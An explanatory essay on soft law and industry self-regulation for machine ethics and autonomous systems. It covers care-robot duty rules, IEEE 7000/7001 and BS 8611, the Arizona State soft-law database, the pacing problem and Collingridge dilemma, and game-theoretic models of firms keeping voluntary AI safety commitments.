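# Soft law and industry self-oversight for machine ethics and autonomous systems

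## What soft law is, and what it governs in machine ethics

Soft law consists of norms that set substantive expectations but that no government directly enforces. It includes professional codes, technical standards, company policies, joint pledges and declarations of principle. Hard law consists of binding statutes, regulations and treaties that a public authority can enforce. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University wrote in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that soft law had become the most common form of AI governance. People disagree about how far anyone should rely on it, most sharply when machines make ethically significant choices.

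Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose behaviour takes account of ethical considerations. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a report by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes researchers' attempts to build sensitivity to these considerations into robots and software. The machines are autonomous systems, which select and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. Examples include self-driving cars, weapons that pick their own targets, and AI models that run long tasks alone.

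### A care robot, and the decisions behind it

A care-home robot might remind residents to take their medicine. If a resident declines, the robot can accept the refusal, remind her again later, or tell a nurse. Researchers have worked through many versions of this "medication dilemma", according to *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024). The paper simulates a version in which the resident snoozes one reminder and acknowledges the next, but the robot then detects that she has not taken the medicine.

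*Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article, describes an early working system that ran on Nao, a humanoid robot. Its programmers, who wrote the article, gave the robot three duties: to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the autonomy of a competent adult. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good it could do, and how long the harm would take to arrive and the benefit to disappear. The robot uses this information to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty over time. It emails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. A learning algorithm produced the rule for weighing the duties against each other by generalising from cases that people had already judged.

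*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides diabetes patients through diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. It follows nine explicit rules of the form "if this, then that, unless". When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it offers encouragement. If it has already done that, it asks on its screen how the patient is and what they would prefer, such as a longer rest. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The software checks these conditions in order, and the last "unless" that holds overrides everything above it. The order therefore determines whether the patient's choice or safety takes priority.

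In simulation and on a real robot, the software followed its rules with negligible delay. The engineering is the easy part to check, but people also had to decide that a machine should handle this choice at all, which duties it should weigh, and in what order the clauses should run. The programmers of the Nao robot held that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about the right answer. This is a norm about what people may build, and no other laboratory was obliged to follow it.

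De Sanctis and colleagues asked outside experts to comment on their rules and ran the trials themselves, which is reasonable for a research prototype. But a hospital buying a thousand such robots would want to know who had tested them, against what, and whether the maker could have left out the awkward cases. If a robot respects a patient's refusal and the patient collapses, the blame might fall on the programmer who ordered the clauses, the doctor who typed in too low a figure for harm, the manufacturer, or the care home. Courts applying ordinary liability law will eventually settle a given case, but that law gives engineers little guidance beforehand on how to order the clauses.

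Machine ethics is therefore something to govern, and some writers also treat it as a tool of governance. Wallach and colleagues list it as a technological solution, alongside hard law, soft governance and industry self-governance. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and counts coding ethics into a machine as "process soft law". On that view, the "unless" clauses in the rehabilitation robot are themselves soft law. This stretches the term a long way, since software runs its instructions whether or not anyone expects it to. But a firm that chooses the duties its product will follow has made a rule that no authority required.

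### Four terms and three scales

The word "directly" matters in the definition of soft law because private parties can still press for compliance. An insurer can refuse to cover a care home whose robots do not meet a standard, and a customer can refuse to buy the robots. This pressure may be heavy, but the standard remains soft law because no public authority is applying it.

In self-regulation, an industry or firm writes its own rules and applies them to itself. In co-regulation, industry writes or administers rules that a public authority approves or backs. Both terms describe who makes and administers the rules, whereas "hard" and "soft" describe who can enforce them, and people often confuse the two distinctions. Governments also issue plenty of soft law. South Korea's government, for instance, began a robot ethics charter in 2007, though Marchant reports that no final version ever appeared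 online.

Research on treaties offers a finer distinction than hard versus soft law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales, which Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of its five authors, also used in their own account of why states choose soft law.

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds the actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct under the general rules and procedures of law.
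- **Precision** is the degree to which a rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each scale is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A statutory cap on a pollutant scores high on all three. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that strong courts have made precise over time. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was binding and detailed but gave almost no authority to any third party. Group of 7 meetings score low on all three. Abbott and colleagues reserve "hard" for arrangements in which at least obligation and delegation are high, and treat everything between that and a complete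 absence of legalization as some form of soft law.

Their usage differs slightly from Marchant's. They avoided defining law by coercive enforcement, since almost no international institution would qualify. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, is legally binding but soft on two of the three scales, because its language is general and hortatory and no independent body oversees it. For companies and their robots, the enforcement test is more useful, because national authorities have the power to enforce the law. The scales then help describe how soft-law instruments differ from one another.

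They measure only form. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could investigate it separately. Even a more precise rule does not necessarily have a stronger effect. Drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a 55-mile-an-hour limit.

Self-regulation normally scores low on obligation and delegation because the firm answers to itself, and the firm chooses how precise its rules are. Co-regulation increases delegation by involving a public authority, but it may not change the level of obligation.

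### The kinds of instrument

**Professional codes** apply to individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018 to call for extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. The association can discipline or expel members who break the code, but programmers don't need a licence to work, so an expelled member can continue to write robot software.

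**Technical standards** are the most developed soft law for robots. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also publishes standards, launched a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Its best-known product is IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. A company using it works with selected stakeholders to identify and rank the values that matter, turns those values into design requirements, and keeps a record linking each requirement to its value. The process does not dictate the resulting requirements, so two care-robot makers could both follow it and reach opposite rules about when to call the nurse.

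The standard took a little over five years. According to IEEE (2021), the project was approved on 30 June 2016, and the text was approved on 16 June 2021 and published on 15 September 2021. In IEEE's (2021) launch announcement, the working group's vice-chair said that test users had identified ten issues per person and called this a massive improvement on existing methods. The announcement gives no figure for the existing methods, so the comparison is hard to assess.

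IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is a different sort of document because an assessor can pass or fail a machine against it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the drafters made transparency testable. They identified five groups who need to understand a machine: its users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group they set a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. Each level above 0 specifies a property, and the assessor determines only whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 matched what well-designed machines already offered at the time, while some higher levels depended on research still under way.

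A high level of explainability might mean that the user of a care robot can ask what it would do if she forgot her medicine and get a plain answer. Investigators need a record of events and ideally of the machine's internal decisions, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Such records help establish who is responsible for harm. IEEE (2022) names care robots and automated vehicles as examples within the standard's scope. It dates the project's approval to December 2016 and the standard's publication to 4 March 2022, more than five years later.

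The British Standards Institution (BSI) published an older standard, BS 8611 *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), in April of that year as a guide to the ethical design of robots, and replaced it in March 2023. Its central idea is the ethical hazard, which BSI (2023) defines to include psychological and social harm as well as physical danger. A reminder robot that makes a patient feel watched or bullied would plausibly pose such a hazard. BS 8611 offers guidance, whereas IEEE 7001 sets requirements for any system that claims compliance. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a high level of transparency for lawyers under IEEE 7001 might include evidence that the maker used BS 8611 to assess ethical risks.

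Johnson and Bowman (2021) point out in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions* that the law does not require firms to follow a technical standard unless a legislature or treaty incorporates it. Firms may comply anyway for the sake of trade or reputation. Johnson and Bowman add that participation fees can shut out groups without money, and that standards bodies can set norms faster than governments. IEEE 7000, however, took five years to develop.

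**Company policies** can appear quickly because they need no outside committee. In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles for the company's AI work. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the Arizona State research, classes them as purely internal. They shape what employees do and give the public some idea of what to expect. Google applies them to itself and can rewrite them alone. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have since adopted more detailed policies called safety frameworks. Each framework states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

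Companies make **multi-company pledges** in front of their peers as well as the public. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Amazon were the early members of the Partnership on AI, which later admitted groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Its published tenets include opposing AI technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights. In 2019 Marchant was still waiting to see whether the partnership would move beyond general tenets to specific practices. Like company policies, these pledges are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires.

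**Intergovernmental principles** come from states but do not legally bind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly high-income countries, issued its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted principles drawn largely from them a month later. Johnson and Bowman welcomed this but doubted its reach, because states opt in, have little incentive to comply, and may find the principles too vague to align their national rules.

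The table shows how the examples rate on the three scales. The rating for technical standards (low, high and low) comes from Abbott and colleagues, and the others are our own, based on their criteria.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing society's code of ethics (2018) | Low | Low | Low to moderate: the society can discipline members |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Low | High on process, none on outcome | Low |
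| IEEE 7001 (2022) | Low | High | Low |
| BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Google's AI principles (2018) | Low | Low | Low |
| Partnership on AI tenets | Low | Low | Low |
| OECD AI principles (2019) | Low | Low | Low |

### What the Arizona State database found

The best count of soft law programmes for AI comes from Gutierrez and Marchant at Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Innovation. They ran a scoping review, a systematic search that maps what exists on a subject without grading its quality. They included programmes that met the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by the end of 2019. In a Carnegie Council interview, *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez explained that a programme could address any issue and come from any institution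 or jurisdiction. The search found 634 programmes from 2001 onwards, and the team coded each one for 14 variables and its text for 93 themes and sub-themes.

Only 20 of the programmes dated from before 2015, and about 90% appeared between 2017 and 2019. They consisted of 344 recommendations and strategies, 158 statements of principle, 60 standards, 23 professional guidelines or codes, 21 partnerships, 16 certification or voluntary programmes, and 12 voluntary moratoriums or bans.

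Public bodies created many of the soft law programmes, either alone or with companies and non-profits. They created 36% alone, and alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%. Alliances of companies and non-profits created 12%. In the United States, according to *Soft law 2.0*, private firms acting alone produced 23% of programmes, about the same as government. In Europe, such firms produced 1.4% and government produced 51%.

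About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* describes the same finding as about two-thirds having no public mechanism to ensure the programme delivered. The compilers sorted the mechanisms by whether they relied on people inside or outside the organisation, and whether they were tools or roles. Staff training, a budget and an internal committee count as inside, and third-party verification as outside.

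The 30% figure is too harsh in that over half the database consists of recommendations and strategies, many of which contain no enforceable commitments, and some organisations may have had procedures they never published. It is also too generous, because a training course was enough to count as a mechanism, and the figure includes any mechanism a programme mentioned, whether or not it worked. Even a real mechanism needs somebody who wants to use it, and *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) treats building one as the step that follows once an organisation is convinced that enforcement serves its own interests.

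The count also stops in 2019, before frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks, so it covers the period when most AI soft law was general advice. Because so many texts overlapped and some were inconsistent, Marchant and others proposed a coordinating committee to keep track of them.

### Two hard cases

Newer arrangements mix voluntary promises with statutes, and the definition has to cope with them.

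Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and use it to show that they comply with a binding statute. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, probably with more effort and less certainty. The code is soft law if the authority cannot punish a company for departing from it when the company has satisfied the statute another way. In that case, the enforceable duty lies in the statute. The code is also co-regulation, because a public authority backs it.

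That answer is correct, but if the other route is expensive enough, every sensible company will sign, and a code that is voluntary on paper will operate much like a rule. On the three scales, such a code is odd because it combines a low obligation to sign with a regulator that has strong powers to judge the result. Abbott and colleagues found that, among states, real judicial authority hardly ever went with weak legal obligation.

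The other case is a safety framework that a statute requires the company to publish. If the statute goes no further, the duty to publish is hard law and the contents remain soft. The company may promise a great deal or very little, and a regulator can fine it for failing to publish but not for breaking a promise. A legislature can also require the company to follow what it has published, as California did for the largest frontier developers with its 2025 statute SB 53. The promises are then enforceable while they remain in the framework, even though the company chose their content. This gives the company a reason to promise less and to use vague wording, because a public authority can hold it to any precise commitment.

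## The argument that legislation is too slow

Most defences of soft law for AI start from the pacing problem, the gap that opens because a technology often changes faster than the law that should govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) cites a warning from as early as 1986 by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, that technological change was outpacing the law. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, grants that "there has always been a pacing problem", but according to Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, he worries that the pace has since increased sharply.

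Wallach and Gary Marchant have made the case for AI in several papers. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond.
2. Rules made too early or too late do harm.
3. Soft law is quick to adopt and revise, and it can cross borders.
4. Therefore soft law should carry most of the load for now.

Marchant would still pursue binding rules wherever they fit a particular application, and he expects them to be piecemeal. His case for soft law also doesn't rest only on speed. AI cuts across industries and agencies, and no existing agency is responsible for some of the worries about it, such as unemployment or people's relationships with machines. A faster legislature would still face those problems, though it could create an agency to deal with them.

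### How law falls behind

Marchant's chapters in the 2011 book describe two faults. The first is that legislators write statutes as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 Congress set penalties for smoggy states that increased with how far their ozone levels exceeded the existing standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the penalties stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals may do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't fix the clause until 1996.

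The institutions themselves are also slowing down. American agencies must produce more and more analysis for a rule to survive in court, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts are no quicker. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals judges ruled on conduct that was six years old, which they said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Marchant (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, adds an example from AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices on the assumption that they will stay the same, but some devices keep learning after approval. The agency explored a more flexible scheme for complex software, then concluded in 2022 that the old statute governing its work did not allow it.

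Marchant calls his 2011 examples anecdotal and notes that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has slowed. His figures for the speed of technology are counts of such things as patents, journals and transistors. They show that science is growing, but not that law is failing. Law can also fail for reasons other than slowness. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, as Marchant and colleagues report, separates four problems: the law may leave a new risk uncontrolled, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, regulate too much or too little, or become obsolete. Only the first clearly calls for a new rule quickly. A court decision or brief agency guidance can often settle the second.

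### Slow or unwilling

Legislatures can move quickly when they want to. The foreword to the 2011 book gives the example of the Luddites, skilled English weavers who began smashing textile machines in November 1811. By the following spring, Parliament had made machine-breaking a hanging offence. More recently, China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

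Marchant expects that a disaster is the most likely trigger for comprehensive AI law, and that the resulting law will fit badly. The hanging of weavers supports his concern about hurried legislation. But this answer replaces the claim that legislatures cannot act in time with the claim that they act badly when they rush, which is about the quality of lawmaking and would need its own evidence.

A bigger difficulty is that one of Marchant's own reasons describes a preference. He writes that governments are "reluctant to impede innovation" while they compete with other countries. A 2016 White House report recorded experts' view that broad regulation of AI research would be inadvisable, and in 2020 the US budget office told agencies to consider non-regulatory approaches. A House of Lords committee heard similar advice in 2018 and recommended a voluntary code. These bodies had looked at the question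 and decided to hold back, so their inaction is weak evidence that governments cannot keep up.

Governments may have been sensible to delay regulation. Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) compares regulation to a real option, an investment that a firm can make now or postpone until it knows more. On this view, a government that declines to regulate today has only postponed the decision. The comparison is useful, but an option has value only while its holder can exercise it, and the people who profit from a technology can make later regulation much harder.

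Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes how opponents of control argue that an activity is too small to matter, too valuable to burden, or impossible to clean up at a reasonable cost. They often win at first. Climate change is his clearest example of delay that slow science cannot explain. Researchers had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and he attributes most of the later "controversy" to material and ideological interests. If lobbying causes the delay, soft law may not remedy it, since the same firms will help write the code of conduct.

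### The Collingridge dilemma

The second premise is that rules can come too early or too late. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic statement of this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980), calling it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects, because those depend on how others will build, sell and use it. By the time the effects are plain, firms, customers and routines depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

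During the first trial of a care robot that reminds residents to take their medicine, the maker could rewrite the reminder policy in an afternoon, but nobody would yet know whether residents come to feel watched. Researchers might have the answer ten years later. By then, thousands of care homes may have cut their night staff because they have the robots, and a rule that switches off the reminders would leave nobody to remind residents.

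Wallach and Marchant (2019) conclude in *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* that traditional regulation will produce "no regulation or bad regulation". Marchant's earlier work gives examples of the danger of acting too early. American juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before scientists had gathered adequate data. In 2011 he thought it was too soon to regulate nanotechnology, because its direction and risks were so uncertain that even a definition was hard to settle.

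Parson accepts that the dilemma is real but rejects the fatalistic reading of it. He reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so a regulator can measure a novel engine's exhaust without understanding the engine. In other cases, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not calculate the risks precisely, so they built in several layers of protection. Control usually came late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but it did catch up. Parson adds that this counts as success only where the environment can withstand the delay, and the same condition surely applies to machines.

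His hard cases include harms that work through people's reactions to a technology, and technologies so loosely defined that one name covers very different things. He puts artificial intelligence in the second group. This suggests assessing the premise separately for each kind of AI. Legislators have understood the harm of a car hitting a pedestrian for a century, and they can set a limit on crashes by driverless cars without knowing how the software works. A companion robot that slowly changes how lonely people deal with their families is much closer to what Collingridge had in mind. The case for delaying legislation is far stronger for the robot than for the car, a difference that arguments about "AI" in general obscure.

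The dilemma also applies to soft law. The drafters of an early code know no more about the future than an early legislature does, but they can correct mistakes more easily because changing the code doesn't require a new statute. This helps with the first half of the dilemma but not the second, which soft law may make worse. Once an industry depends on a product, a legislature can overrule the industry's objections, while a voluntary code needs the industry's consent.

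Collingridge's argument also fits poorly with self-regulation. His remedy was to keep technologies easy to correct, rather than to improve forecasting. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) find that writers on responsible innovation cite him more than they engage with his work. They stress that he wanted to move control of technology away from incumbent interests, whereas a code drafted by the leading firms moves control towards those firms.

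### Statutes that can change

Even if traditional statutes are too rigid, legislatures can pass other kinds. Marchant's 2011 chapter lists nine possible remedies for the pacing problem, most of which would make law itself more adaptable.

- **Delegation.** A statute can leave the details to an agency or an independent commission. The agency can sometimes issue a "direct final rule" without a round of public comment, and withdraw it if substantial objections arrive.
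- **Goals in place of methods.** British financial regulators have set general principles of conduct and left firms to work out how to meet them.
- **Expiry.** A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on therapeutic cloning over a permanent ban, partly because its expiry would force everyone to look at the question again.
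- **Scheduled review.** California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission vehicles came with a review every two years.

None of these methods works perfectly. California's reviews let regulators adjust to what carmakers could build, but also brought repeated delays, uncertainty and strategic behaviour by companies. A review date is easy to ignore if the law does not expire automatically. Marchant reports that every US environmental statute had passed its date for reauthorisation. Delegation shifts the delay to agencies, which have also become slow to make rules, and the Food and Drug Administration's abandoned software scheme shows that an agency can adapt only as far as its statute allows. Bennett Moses warns against expecting too much of clever drafting. She argues that the goal should be a legal system that, as a whole, keeps treating technologies fairly as they evolve, rather than "technology-neutral"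 wording.

But the pacing problem does not by itself justify relying on soft law, because there are other remedies. The 2011 book ends by recommending some combination of adaptive governance, soft law and institutional reform. By 2019 Marchant was describing soft law as what would fill the gap, at least in the short term. Anyone who accepts the first two premises could just as well conclude that Congress should write laws that expire, or give an agency broader powers. Marchant can reply that Congress is unlikely to do either. That political forecast had held up well in the United States as of 2023, when he reported that Congress had still enacted no substantive controls on AI.

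### How quick is soft law?

Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, favour soft law partly because people can adopt and modify it more quickly than legislation. A company can write a policy in a week, but IEEE 7000, the process standard for ethical design, took more than five years. The European Union's AI Act took less time to go from proposal to entry into force, though many of its duties applied only later. In 2019 Marchant expected all fourteen standards in the IEEE series by the end of 2021, but in 2023 he still described the series as under development. Johnson and Bowman report that an international committee on AI standards that began work in 2017 had finished nine by November 2021, a reasonable pace but not obviously faster than legislation.

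How quickly rules can be made seems to depend on how many people have to agree. An international standards body is slow for much the same reasons as a legislature. Some of the delay in lawmaking comes from hearing objections from the people a rule will affect. Johnson and Bowman warn that standard-setting may lack transparency and democratic legitimacy. Easy revision also has a drawback, because a firm can weaken its own policy as quickly as it can tighten it.

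The argument against legislation is stronger when rules must cross borders. Treaties take years, bind only the states that join, and do not directly cover companies, whereas engineers in Seoul and Munich can follow the same technical standard without any diplomacy. But hard law can also have effects abroad. Johnson and Bowman thought that strict rules in a market as large as the European Union might raise standards elsewhere, because AI developers want to sell in the EU.

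The larger problem with the premise is that adopting a norm quickly does little good if nobody follows it. Most of the AI programmes in the Arizona State database mentioned no means of enforcement. Even the 2011 book's chapter on codes of conduct, which focuses on codes meant to keep biologists from aiding weapons programmes, concluded that such codes had yet to do much good in practice, though drafting them might educate those involved.

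### "Second best"

Marchant acknowledges soft law's limits, calling it a "second best solution" that is often "the only game in town". He likes to adapt Churchill's remark about democracy to say that soft law is the worst form of governance except for all the others. He made the same defence for Carnegie Council in 2021, recalling that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, so people who held out for one would have had no code either.

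The slowness of legislation is a strong argument against doing nothing until it arrives, but Marchant concedes that soft law has many weaknesses. The "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" don't, and firms use soft law to look as if they are dealing with a problem. Vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and the public finds voluntary rules less reassuring than regulation. He also admits that guidelines work better when following them suits every company. AI will require some that cut profits, he acknowledges, such as not deploying ways to manipulate people, and a machine's ethics matter most in these cases.

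The defence also depends on there being nothing better than soft law, so it fails wherever a legislature is able and willing to act competently. Soft law can also be the best available option and still be inadequate. It was presented as a temporary measure, but reliance on it has lasted a long time. Marchant wrote in 2011 that regulators would have to rely on soft law at least initially, in 2019 that it would fill the gap in the short term, and in 2023 that it would probably dominate AI governance for some time to come.

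### Keeping up and slowing down

Marchant's argument supports the claim that soft law can keep up with a technology, but not the claim that it can slow one down, though people often confuse the two. In 2011 he set out two possible responses to the pacing problem, slowing the technology or speeding up the law. He judged the first highly unlikely to succeed with any technology of great economic, psychological or military value. He considered the precautionary principle, under which regulators delay a technology until its makers can show that it is safe, and thought it too ambiguous to solve the problem alone. Blocking nanotechnology, for example, might cause more deaths through lost treatments than it prevented. He presents soft law as a way to speed up rulemaking, on the assumption that the technology will keep advancing.

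The word "pacing" adds to the confusion, because some people now use it to mean limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Marchant set that option aside. A voluntary code could include a promise to pause, and firms might keep it, but his argument gives no reason to expect that they would. Drafters who revise a care-robot standard every spring have solved the pacing problem, in his sense, for that standard, even if the robots double in number and ability each year.

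## Why firms keep or break promises that no one can enforce

A care-robot maker that follows IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, may have to build a recorder for the robot's decisions and pay someone to assess it, while a competitor that skips the standard can sell a cheaper robot sooner. Although no inspector checks on either company, firms do keep some promises of this kind. The usual explanation is that people other than regulators can penalize firms that break them.

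### Who can apply pressure

Some of this pressure comes from insurers and customers. Marchant reports that some insurers made a risk-management programme a condition of liability cover for nanotechnology, and they could do the same for AI. Funding agencies and journals could make similar demands of researchers, and companies of their suppliers. A public buyer, such as a health service, could write the standard into its contracts.

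Courts can add pressure without enforcing the standard itself. If a robot injures a resident, her lawyer can offer the manufacturer's departure from a well-known standard as evidence that the company did not take reasonable care. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then fails to follow it, though this threat applies only to companies that have made such a commitment.

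Legislators can push firms to keep their promises by threatening to regulate. Video-game publishers created their own age-rating system to avoid government regulation, according to *Soft law 2.0*. But the threat works only if firms believe it, and governments weaken it when they announce that they prefer voluntary measures, as several did for AI.

Reputation does not reliably make firms keep their promises. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe an industry's reputation as a commons, which all its firms share and any of them can damage. Industry polls found that Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Individual companies therefore got little credit for a clean record or blame for a dirty one. A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to organise, but it gives each firm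 only a weak reason to behave well. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government already distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

Employees can refuse to do the work or tell outsiders about it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes the Volkswagen engineers who objected to software that kept diesel emissions within the limit only when it detected an inspection. They complained to managers but did not go to the authorities.

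### Testing a code on engineers

A professional code might give such engineers a stronger basis for refusing. McNamara and colleagues tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers recruited for having at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

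The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the dilemmas, among either students or professionals. In a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. The students' answers depended more on whether they knew the news story. Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen afterwards, and none of them would write the software. Remembering a scandal may influence decisions more than seeing a code, although students who follow the news could differ in other ways too.

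The experiment measured what people said they would do after a few minutes' reading, and its sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code did more than a general reminder. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices among people who saw a code. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly. Still, it offers little support for the hope that a code alone will help an engineer resist pressure from a manager who wants the product shipped.

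### A race between two firms

Nearly all these pressures depend on somebody finding out what a firm has done and then making it lose more than it gained. An invented example shows how detection and the penalty are related. Two firms are developing the same kind of AI model, and each has promised to finish its safety tests before release. A careful firm finishes them and a fast firm skips some. The numbers stand for whatever the firms care about, presumably mostly profit.

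| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Each firm gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it, so the promise is worth making. But if B keeps it, A can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Each firm gains 1 by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so two firms that care only about these payoffs will both break it, even though both would get more if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

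Now suppose that outsiders detect a breach with probability *d* and that a firm that is caught incurs a penalty *P*. If the other firm keeps its promise, breaking the promise is worth 4 − *dP* on average and keeping it is worth 3, so the firm does better by keeping it only if *dP* is more than 1. With a penalty of 2 and a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.6, and the firm still gains 0.4 by cheating. At 50% it breaks even, and above 50% it does better by keeping the promise.

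A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but only to a point. If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty must exceed 3.3. At 10%, it must exceed 10, which is two and a half times what the winner of the race earns, and a company might go bankrupt before paying that much. This is one reason so many proposals for AI oversight focus on raising the chance of detection.

A rival can sometimes punish a broken promise. Suppose the race has many rounds, and each firm will go fast in every round after the other's first breach. A firm that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of the 3 per round it would get by keeping its promise. The promise holds if a firm values the next round at least a third as much as the present one, which is not a demanding condition. But the rival must be able to see the breach, and there must be a next round. A firm has little reason to worry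 about later rounds if it expects whichever company first builds very powerful AI to win for good.

Enforcement can also leave two signatories worse off than having no agreement if a third firm never signed. Suppose the third firm always goes fast, a careful firm gets 0 if any rival is fast, and a fast firm gets 4 if it is the only one and 1 otherwise. Signatories that cheat face a penalty of 2 and a 60% chance of detection. A signatory that stays careful gets 0, while one that cheats gets 1 minus an expected penalty of 1.2, so both keep their word and the outsider gets 4. Each signatory would have got 1 if neither had signed. They would be wise to leave the agreement, or to sign only on condition that all three do.

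The outsider is also a free rider if it benefits from the good name that the others' restraint earns for the industry. A member can free-ride too, by signing and then skimping on the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding as one of three threats to such schemes, along with adverse selection, in which poor performers join to disguise themselves, and moral hazard, in which members slacken once nobody can check on them.

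### A published model of the race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) built a more detailed model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers compete for a prize over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which lower its payoff, or skips them, which multiplies its speed by *s*. In the main runs, *s* is 1.5, the prize is 10,000, and the developers share a benefit of 4 per round, so the prize accounts for nearly all they can gain. With probability *p*, a winner that skipped the precautions suffers a disaster and loses everything it gained. The developers belong to a population of 100, meet in pairs, and tend to copy whoever is earning more.

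Whether speed is a problem depends on the disaster risk, *p*. Two careful developers split the prize. Two fast ones split it *s* times as quickly but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so they do better than the careful pair if *s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1. At a speed of 1.5, that means a risk below about 33%. Copying favours speed whenever 3*s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1, because a fast developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. At the same speed, that means a risk below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would earn more if everyone were careful, but they drift towards being fast.

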